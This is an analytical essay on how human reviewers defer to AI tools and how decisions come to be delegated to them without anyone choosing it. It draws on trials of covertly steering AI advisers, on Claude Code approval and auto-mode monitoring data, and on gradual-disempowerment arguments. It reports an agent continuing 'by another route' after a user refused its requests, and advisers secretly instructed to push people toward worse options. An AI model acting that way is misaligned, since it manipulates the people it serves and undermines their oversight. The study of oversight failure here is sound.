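*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of automation bias as using AI "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". A claims reviewer does this when they read the AI's recommendation to refuse a claim and check nothing else. If the recommendation is wrong and the reviewer follows it, they make what *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* calls a commission error, which means acting on a mistaken output without taking account of information that contradicts it.

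A persuaded reviewer does think about the case. Suppose the tool writes that this kind of stain takes months to form, and the reviewer considers this and is convinced. The reviewer now has a reason that they can state and a colleague could rebut.

An advisory tool can determine the outcome by persuading people who are free to decide otherwise. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, who gave some AI advisers a hidden instruction to steer people towards a worse option. The 233 participants considered decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, and rated their options before and after talking to an adviser. Advisers with the hidden instruction raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold, yet at least three-quarters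 of the people who used them called them helpful.

Reasonable trust in a tool rests on evidence about the tool rather than about the individual claim. A reviewer who has checked 300 of the tool's recommendations on cracked windows against the files, and found two mistakes, has good reason to sign the next one after a brief look. This isn't strictly deference, because the tool's record gives the reviewer an independent reason to prefer its answer. Its record on windows is not a reason to follow it on house fires.

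All these reviewers sign the same forms while the tool is right, and they behave differently only when something changes. If the insurer starts using the tool for a new type of claim, the reviewer with reasonable trust goes back to reading files, while the one with automation bias carries on as before. If a colleague points out the plumber's report, the persuaded reviewer may change their mind again.

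### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

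The researchers asked 50 analysts who work on causal inference, the use of statistics to tell causes from coincidences, to assess a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service for its members. The analysts were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. The cooperative's board would either roll the service out to every farm or discontinue it. It wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%, but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

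Each analyst therefore had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each choice.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
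| How to weight the farms | Equally | By production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining | Levels, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled | All members | 81% |

A competent analyst could defend either option in every row. But each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it above or below the threshold set by the board.

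A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option when the choice came up and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change sides if the data clearly went against that option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

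The analysts followed the agent on 86% of the four analytical choices. An agent with no influence would have scored 50%, since anyone's choices match a coin flip half the time. The 86% is what we would expect if the agent settled 72% of the choices and the analysts settled the other 28% themselves, matching the coin by luck on half of those (72 + 14 = 86). Herdagdelen and colleagues measured the agent's share by comparing analysts whose agents leaned in opposite directions, and got 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). By the counterfactual test, the agent had real authority over nearly three-quarters of the choices.

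In 38 cases, analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, but gave way when the agent argued for something different.

### Influence that arrived before the recommendation

Whether the agent favoured or opposed a rollout mattered less. When it favoured one, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, and when it opposed one, 36% did. The difference, 17 points before rounding, could fairly easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could push analysts into making a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but chance could also explain this result (*p* = 0.110).

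The analysts did not keep control of the recommendation. Once an analyst had an estimate, the board's threshold left little to decide, and the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the estimate. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue from the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The insurer's tool had a similar influence through the shortlist of repair firms.

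### What the analysts knew about it

After the task, the analysts explained each choice without access to the conversation. In these explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had resisted at least once (73).

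The 15% figure is easy to over-interpret. The survey question was why an analyst had picked one option over the other, and people naturally answer that with a reason, without saying where they got it. Some of the agent's arguments may also have been standard ones that analysts would have used anyway. The analysts recalled most of their choices accurately, but a manager who read their explanations would have seen sensible technical reasons and very little sign of where they came from.

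Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. KIberblick reports that on 39% of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deference. On 77% of choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken any position, and many analysts probably had no view for it to overturn. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might prefer the other option, so an analyst who was persuaded after careful thought had usually heard only one side.

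### How far the trial can be trusted

The trial involved one task with invented data, and the result affected no real farms. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. An agronomist with firm opinions about how to measure a harvest might have deferred less.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data, and it does this less well when it is late. It's hard to see how the choice of analysis alone could have produced a 72-point effect, but the borderline results need more caution.

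A bigger limitation is that the agent was instructed to take sides. An ordinary agent might describe both options more evenly, which would give it less influence. It still would not be neutral, because the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs in a check that assigned it no side.

Since both options were defensible, the trial measured who decided, not who made mistakes. An analyst with no preference between two methods could sensibly let the agent choose, and might still have rejected a bad method. So an 86% rate of following reasonable advice doesn't imply the same rate for bad advice. Indifference is a weaker explanation for the 60% of analysts who abandoned a view they had already stated, although a stated preference can be weak.

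### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker and colleagues tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They asked 48 people to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI. They call all 48 physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, see it displayed visually, and freely reject the AI's answer.

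Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten sounds, then lowered it to 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a display from a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every answer the AI gave in the last block was wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode the AI 58% of the time and adopted its wrong answer the other 42%.

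Half of the participants had to classify each sound on their own, with the same recording and display, before seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly over the four blocks. Their final answers became less accurate because they saw the AI's answer, not because the mismatched displays confused them.

Only six of the 48 participants reported without being prompted that they had noticed the AI getting worse. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said its reliability had fallen. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer didn't protect people either. In the last block, the people who did this were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start.

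### When following a bad tool is reasonable

Some of this may have been reasonable trust in a figure that was no longer true. Suppose a doctor working alone judges 80% of heart sounds correctly (an illustrative figure), and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows how often the two would disagree, and which would then be right.

| AI's actual accuracy | Disagreements in ten sounds | Chance that the doctor is right when they disagree |
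|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.2 | 14% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 100% |

A doctor who believes the 96% figure should defer to the AI every time, because the AI would be right in six disagreements out of seven. No single disagreement is strong evidence that the AI has broken, but the doctor should worry when disagreements rise from about two in ten cases to eight in ten.

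The people who judged first had the best chance to notice this, since they saw every disagreement as it happened. Yet only eight of those 24 reported reduced reliability, even when asked. Their confidence in their own first judgements fell during the experiment, although those judgements did not get significantly worse. It also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

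Real tools rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor with a patient in the room has more information than a recording provides. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. But Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience on the results, and the participants had no other patients waiting.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington hiring experiment, Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose applicants for a range of jobs, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, people chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the AI favoured one group, their choices shifted towards that group, and when its bias was severe they followed it about 90% of the time. The applicants were equally qualified, so no single choice was plainly a mistake. Someone auditing one decision at a time could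 approve them all and miss the discrimination.

### Does expertise protect people?

Evidence that senior staff are harder to sway is mixed. In the Anthropic trial, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. But the trial's fifty participants were too few to rule out a moderate difference.

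An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes two older examples. In one, researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered asking prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, but the asking price influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features or their professional judgement. In the other, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the assistance.

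*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) is more encouraging. Twenty professionals with different amounts of data-science experience took the same hiring assessment with the same AI agent, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and completed less of the assessment as a result.

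These findings may be compatible. An invalid solution contains an error that an expert can find, while the analysts in the Anthropic trial were choosing between two valid methods. Expertise could help people spot errors without making them more independent when both options are valid.

### People who resisted

Deference is far from universal, and one of the best counterexamples comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which allegations of abuse or neglect to investigate. They hear the caller's account and can consult hundreds of pieces of data on the family, but the data are hard to use systematically during a call. The county therefore introduced a tool that condenses them into one risk score, with guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores.

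For a while, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. This let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, study how workers responded to real mistakes. The workers changed their behaviour when the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that the workers could look up the correct history in the county's data systems, and that they sent some families for investigation despite low scores.

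They were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones, but they may still have followed many wrong ones. The result shows that people can tell wrong scores from right ones under real working conditions, whereas the participants in the heart-sound experiment mostly could not.

American judges have often gone against risk scores too. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which had made judges consider a score when setting bail. Bail practice changed noticeably at first, but the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Their resistance was not necessarily good judgement, since a judge who returns to an old habit may be ignoring a useful warning. Albright's work on bail also showed that advice can influence judges.

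Family doctors in Britain resisted an AI tool by not using it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* describes the design of a trial in up to 200 general practices in London and Wales. Some practices received stethoscopes with an AI that detects signs of heart disease, and their clinicians could choose when to use them. A year later, most of those practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or used them only irregularly. A tool can't take over doctors' decisions if they don't use it, but low use is little evidence of how a doctor responds after the stethoscope has suggested heart failure. The insurer's reviewers also can't avoid their tool in this way, because every file comes with a recommendation.

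### What separates the two groups

The clearest difference is that Allegheny's call workers had evidence that didn't come through the tool. They had heard the caller, and they could look up the family's records. If a score was low because the software had missed a previous case, the worker could find that case. The people classifying heart sounds had only the recording and its display to consult when they disagreed with the AI, and the 96% figure was a reason to back down. The analysts had plenty of data, but they couldn't use data to work out whether the board cared more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost.

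Having a view of their own seems to make reviewers defer less, but the effect is smaller than one might expect. Analysts who had already stated a preference kept it in 40% of the cases where the agent disagreed. Across all choices, analysts went against the agent 14% of the time. The comparison is rough, because people who state a preference early may be more stubborn. In the heart-sound experiment, everyone in one group had to state a view, and doing so didn't help. A judge's habits from years of setting bail are probably much harder to change than a guess made ten seconds ago.

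People may also defer more when a tool can argue for its advice. The tools in Allegheny and Kentucky produced numerical scores and couldn't respond to objections, while Claude Code could explain why the method it recommended was better and offer to write the code for it. But fluent arguments can't be the whole explanation, because people also deferred to the heart-sound AI, which gave only a one-word answer.

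Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people try harder when the case is real. Nearly all the people who deferred were taking part in experiments, while those who resisted were doing their own jobs. A participant loses nothing if a fictional cooperative makes a poor decision, but a call worker who wrongly dismisses an allegation may leave a child in danger. If so, laboratory figures overstate how much reviewers would defer at work.

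There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The tools in Allegheny and Kentucky were simple statistical models, while today's systems are right more often and can defend their answers. The experiments lasted about an hour or less, too short for anyone to become complacent. A good test would randomise the advice of a modern tool inside a real organisation over many months. Until someone runs one, the 86% follow rate shows that people can defer this much, but it isn't an estimate of how often staff on claims desks do.

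### When the tool is better than the reviewer

However, if a tool is more accurate than its reviewers, they will often make better decisions by following it. An organisation that encourages them to decide independently could therefore cause more mistakes.

In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right on nine sounds out of ten, while the people using it were right on about eight. They must have overturned more of its right answers than its wrong ones, and would have done better to copy it. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who departed from a nearly perfect AI would also have done better to follow it.

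The Anthropic trial supports the same conclusion. Six of the 11 analysts who did the task without AI made a methodological or coding error serious enough to invalidate their result, compared with three of the 50 who worked with the agent. Those with the agent were also faster, taking a median of 65 minutes rather than 90. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results, and the group was very small. Still, a cooperative that wanted a sound analysis would have had good reason to prefer the analysts who mostly did what the agent suggested.

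This argument is right but incomplete. There is no good reason to make a reviewer spend twelve minutes on a claim only to reach a worse answer. If someone has confirmed that the insurer's tool handles cracked-window claims better than its reviewers do, the insurer should probably let the tool settle them.

A tool that is better than its reviewers today may not stay better. Copying the AI in the first block would have raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. In the last block, it would have lowered their accuracy by 58 points, because the AI was wrong every time. At those rates, copying would improve accuracy overall only if the tool worked as well as it did in the first block for nearly seven times as long as it was completely broken. Tools seldom fail that badly, so copying may often be the better policy over a year. But it is safe only if somebody is watching for failures,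 and a reviewer who has learned to copy the tool is a poor choice for that job. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to do it, because they can monitor results over many patients.

An organisation is more likely to arrange such monitoring if it has delegated the decision openly, as the insurer's committee might with claims under €500. The tool may be just as accurate where reviewers defer to it without anyone having approved the practice. Its accuracy may be a good reason to delegate the decision, but it doesn't show that anyone with the power to do so has delegated it.

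Some decisions also can't be compared on accuracy. Whether "productivity" should mean more crops per hectare or per unit of cost depends on what the cooperative wants, so neither a better statistician nor a better AI can settle it for the board. The board could have told the analysts which measure to use or to accept whatever the agent proposed. It did neither, and in most cases a coin toss determined the choice.

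Outside an experiment, the agent would follow its usual preferences rather than a coin. Since it chose the same five options in 91% of unprompted runs, two such agents working separately would match on all five about 83% of the time. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus. If the cooperative's board hired a second analyst to check the first, and both followed their agents, the two reports would probably agree, and the board would take the agreement as confirmation.

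## Why no one chooses the delegation

The farming cooperative's board never voted to let an AI agent choose how to measure a harvest. An insurer's tool could come to settle nearly every claim in much the same way, without anyone deciding that it should. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each time a reviewer approves a recommendation without a full check, that approval is reasonable by itself.
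2. None of these approvals is a decision about who decides claims.
3. Different people change the staffing, targets, software defaults and thresholds that shape the reviewers' work, and they do it for other reasons.
4. Managers read agreement as proof that the tool works, which justifies less checking.

If all four premises hold, real authority moves to the tool without anyone deciding that it should. Each premise fails in some organisations, so the argument shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

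### One reasonable approval at a time

Suppose the tool is wrong on 2% of claims, a wrong decision causes €250 of harm on average, and a reviewer's time costs €45 an hour. An eight-minute check then costs €6 and prevents an average of €5 of harm. On those figures, the reviewer is right to skip the check on this claim and on each of the next thousand.

But a check also gives the insurer a little information about the tool. If a software update raises the error rate to 10%, each check prevents €25 of harm, and reviewers should go back to reading files. At 1,000 claims a week, signing everything unread would then do €25,000 of harm a week, while checking everything would cost €6,000. The insurer would find this out only if some reviewers were still checking. A reviewer who weighs the €6 cost of a check against the €5 of harm it usually prevents leaves out the value of this information, because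 most of the benefit goes to future claimants and a single check contributes very little.

The economist Alfred Kahn described this kind of outcome in 1966 as the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells. The train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little to keep the line going and closed it in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay. They had wanted the train to be there in a snowstorm, but the railway could not learn that from their driving on fine days. An insurer likewise needs its reviewers most in the week when the tool breaks. By then they may have lost the habit of reading files, and no one has to announce that loss as the railway had to announce its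 closure.

This premise is weaker in cases far above the €250 average. A wrong refusal after a house fire might cost a family €100,000, so even a 2% chance of error justifies hours of checking. Also, if claimants take a signature to mean that someone considered their claim, a reviewer who signs without reading it is misleading them, even if the saving is sensible.

None of these signatures transfers the right to decide. A reviewer who signs a refusal decides one claim and keeps the right to decide the next. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines good delegation as a sequence of decisions that transfer authority and responsibility, with clear roles and boundaries. After 10,000 signatures, the tool may hold nearly all the real authority, though nobody has set its limits or agreed to answer for its mistakes.

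A reviewer might privately decide to stop opening files on claims under €500. That would leave those claims to the tool, but the reviewer has no power to make this choice on the insurer's behalf, so the delegation is still silent. Many reviewers probably never make even a private decision. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking once they have accepted someone's authority. A reviewer could develop one towards a tool that has been right all year, and would find it hard to say when it began.

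### Many people changing other things

Four changes might happen at the insurer over a year. After a bad storm, the operations manager raises the number of claims each reviewer handles. The personnel department ties part of the bonus to claims closed per hour. A software designer preselects the tool's answer to save reviewers a click. Because of inflation, the finance department raises the amount above which a claim needs a second signature.

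Suppose that after each change, reviewers properly check only 70% as many claims as before. The share they check falls from 100% to 70%, then 49%, 34% and 24%. All four people can truthfully say that their change left most of the checking in place. Each had the power to make that change, and none of them was thinking about who decides claims.

The combined effect would be hard to spot in the insurer's paperwork. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that a company describes the same right to decide in several places, including its organisation chart, written procedures and software permissions. Different teams update these descriptions on different timetables, so they stop matching. Shariff's proposal for measuring the mismatch is still untested, but the diagnosis fits the claims desk, where even after all four changes the procedures manual would still require a person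 to consider every claim.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the resulting difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or everyone together, and Thompson (1980) thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He would ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly, then examine their excuses one at a time. At the insurer, the designer might say that preselecting an answer made little difference. The operations manager might say they didn't know how long a proper check takes, which is a poor excuse for someone whose job is to set caseloads.

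People can gradually stop following procedures even in an organisation that takes them very seriously. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Snook's *Friendly Fire* attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Investigators spent almost two years on the case with virtually unlimited resources and found no culprit. Their failure to find one is stronger evidence than a company's own assurance that nobody was to blame, because they were looking for someone.

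The claim that no one chooses the delegation is weakest where a single manager sets both the caseload and the targets, as may happen in a small firm. It also fails where staff are given a target for agreeing with the tool. Whoever told naviHealth's coordinators to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's projections came close to choosing to delegate the decision to it.

### When fewer overrides look like a better tool

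Suppose the insurer's tool handles 1,000 claims a week and gets a constant 2% of them wrong. Reviewers check a random share of the claims, catch every error in the ones they check, and sign the rest unread.

| Share of claims checked | Errors found | Errors missed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Half | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| A tenth | 2 | 18 | 0.2% |

The override rate falls tenfold although the tool has not improved. A manager who mistakes the override rate for the error rate will believe the tool makes two mistakes a week when it makes 20. Paying people to check 1,000 claims to catch two mistakes looks wasteful, so the manager seems to have a good reason to cut checking further.

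A temporary disturbance could start this. Suppose a staff shortage halves the checking in one quarter, so the override rate drops from 2% to 1%. The manager concludes that the tool is now twice as good and halves the checking again. The rate drops to 0.5%, which seems to confirm the conclusion. If the manager keeps halving the checking each quarter, reviewers will be checking only about 6% of claims by the fourth quarter, even if the shortage ended months earlier.

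The solution is to divide the errors found by the number of claims checked. Twenty errors in 1,000 claims, ten in 500 and two in 100 are all a rate of 2%. But the insurer's records show only which claims reviewers signed, not which ones they read. Even if the insurer knew how many they read, 100 checks a week would be too few to give much warning. If the tool's error rate doubled to 4%, reviewers would find an average of four errors a week instead of two, but in nearly one week out of four they would still find two or fewer. If they checked every claim, the increase from 20 errors to 40 would be easy to notice.

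A manager who knows that reviewers still check as many claims as before, and just as carefully, can treat a falling override rate as good evidence that the tool has improved.

NASA made a related mistake before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in one of the booster rockets. Gas had eroded seals on earlier flights, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the next would be safe. On one flight, a seal had eroded to a third of the depth at which one failed in a test, so they spoke of "a safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, replied that the seals were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was wrong and that nobody fully understood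 it.

Feynman found "gradually decreasing strictness" in the rules for the shuttle's main engines as well. Originally, NASA could certify a part for only half the time that two samples had run without failure. After inspectors found cracks in turbine blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds of full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. Officials then argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An insurer would do something similar if it counted a refusal as a mistake only when the claimant won an appeal.

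The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process at NASA the *normalisation of deviance*. Reviewers compared each new sign of damage with what the last review had accepted, so the standard slipped without their noticing. Vaughan had begun by looking for misconduct, but she told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that what she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". In her view, people inside an organisation can come to accept behaviour as normal that outsiders would call deviant.

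NASA's case differs from a claims desk in two ways. NASA held a formal review before each flight and recorded its reasons for accepting the risk, so people with the power to accept it did so knowingly, even if they misjudged it. Its engineers could also examine the seals after the boosters came back. An insurer often has no comparable evidence of wrong refusals, so it could drift further than NASA did with fewer warnings.

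### Coding agents, where software logs the approvals

Software companies and AI laboratories are a good test of the argument because their tools log approvals. Until recently, Anthropic's Claude Code by default requested the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Each request was in effect a recommendation to go ahead, which the user reviewed.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they were quite willing to object to other things.

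One reason for the difference may be that a plan is easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. It looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. The study found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reported problems with agents and files it analysed. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had contained too little information for them to judge it.

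Anthropic also measured how well people catch a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed among real recommendations. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, it replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much stronger evidence than the 97% figure, because there was a right answer and most people missed it. However, the testers had nothing at stake and were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was about to promote an alternative to human approval.

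Approval habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

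That reading is plausible, and it is evidence against treating every drop in approvals as a loss of oversight. But users interrupt for different reasons. The most common (32%) was to supply missing context or corrections. In another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Users who no longer see requests cannot reject them, so some interruptions may just replace rejections. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start. And watching works only for mistakes that someone can undo, because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a database is too late.

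Developers may also have moved their attention to the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes reviewing the code an agent writes from approving the actions it takes while writing it, some of which don't show up in the code. Researchers know little about whether people who review code carefully are also careful when approving actions.

Approving a routine command is reasonable by itself, especially for someone who faces hundreds of requests in a session. But many users did choose to delegate some of these decisions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that an agent runs on their computer. A quarter of sessions began with the checks off.

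Some of these decisions permitted more than they appeared to. About 43% of users had a standing rule that allowed, for example, any command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule is nearly the same as allowing every command. Anthropic notes that many people set up these rules for convenience. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and need not mean growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had tried to set.

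A developer may turn off the approval checks without their employer having decided to allow it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai, whose colleagues hated approving requests but whose company could not safely let them skip the checks. Gusto, another customer, adopted an alternative because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. In such firms, individual choices can add up to a delegation that no one openly makes, because the people making those choices lack the authority to approve it.

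Anthropic's reaction to the 97% is the clearest exception to the argument. It took near-total agreement as a sign that people were clicking without reading, where the claims manager would have taken it as proof that the tool worked. It then openly gave the decision to a second AI system, which in *auto mode* checks each risky action and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and users could switch back.

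In the seeded-error test, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Testers refused only six that it would have let through, so adding a typical human approver would have helped very little. A more attentive approver might help more. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

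A vendor can announce a change openly, and a customer can still adopt it without anyone there deciding to. A small company on the Team plan whose developers had never changed the setting got a notice in the product and a new default. Unless a manager saw the notice and thought about it, nobody in that company decided that software would now approve the agent's actions. Large customers got more protection, since the change was optional for them at first and their administrators were to be warned before it became the default.

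Data on how often people intervene is easier to interpret alongside the tool's success rate, as Anthropic's figures for its own staff show. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That drop alone could mean they had stopped paying attention, but Anthropic also reports that the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. The insurer's manager has intervention figures but usually lacks success rates.

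### Nobody chose, or nobody admits it

Some organisations choose to delegate decisions to a tool and keep quiet about it. A former executive said Cigna's lawyers approved the idea of PxDx, and naviHealth put its targets in writing. Executives may also benefit from not knowing whether staff check the tool's output. If refusing claims without reading them saves the insurer money, a manager who orders an audit risks having to hire more reviewers. Without an audit, the manager can keep saying in good faith that people check every claim. The manager has then chosen only to stay ignorant, but the delegation follows from that choice.

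Vendors also have a clear interest in delegation. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests, and it openly states what the product replaces. Another vendor might sell an insurer a tool to "support" its reviewers, but price it on the assumption that half of them would leave. That vendor would be selling delegation and calling it support, and the insurer's buyers might not notice.

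Staff sometimes warn of the problem too. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about bored employees missing an AI's mistakes. A warning changes the moral position of whoever receives it. Once a reviewer tells the claims director that nobody has time to open the files, the director is choosing to let the tool decide, even if they weren't before.

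An investigator who asks people afterwards will get poor evidence. Vaughan told Davies that she had expected the publicity around Challenger to distort what people said, so she spent years reading documents written before the accident and only then interviewed those involved. The same approach would suit an insurer, and the relevant documents are fairly ordinary.

| Document | Suggests that nobody chose | Suggests that somebody did |
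|---|---|---|
| Business case for the tool | Savings come from writing up claims faster | Savings depend on reviewers spending less time than a proper check takes |
| Staffing plan | Nobody compares the caseload with the time a check takes | A manager makes the comparison and raises the caseload anyway |
| Software change log | Several teams make small changes for local reasons | One person orders a series of changes that all make overriding harder |
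| Emails from reviewers | No warning goes further than a supervisor | A senior manager reads a warning and does nothing |
| Audit plans | Nobody thinks of testing the reviewers | Someone proposes a test and a manager turns it down |

Finding nothing in the right-hand column is only weak evidence of innocence. People can apply pressure in conversation, as Senate staff suspected Medicare Advantage insurers of doing, and a careful manager may avoid putting the comparison in an email. The personnel and design records that the court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over are valuable because many of them date from before anyone had a lawsuit to defend.

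The papers may also show both drift and choice. NASA's standards slipped over years without anyone intending it. But in the hours before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. According to Vaughan, the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. The earlier drift helps explain why the managers wanted so much persuading, but they still made a decision, knowing that the engineers objected.

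### The same argument about society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a very similar argument about whole societies. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a sudden takeover or any AI planning to seize power. On this account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and officials can refuse an order. If AI replaces the workers, soldiers and officials, that dependence ends, and voting and buying lose much of their force as well.

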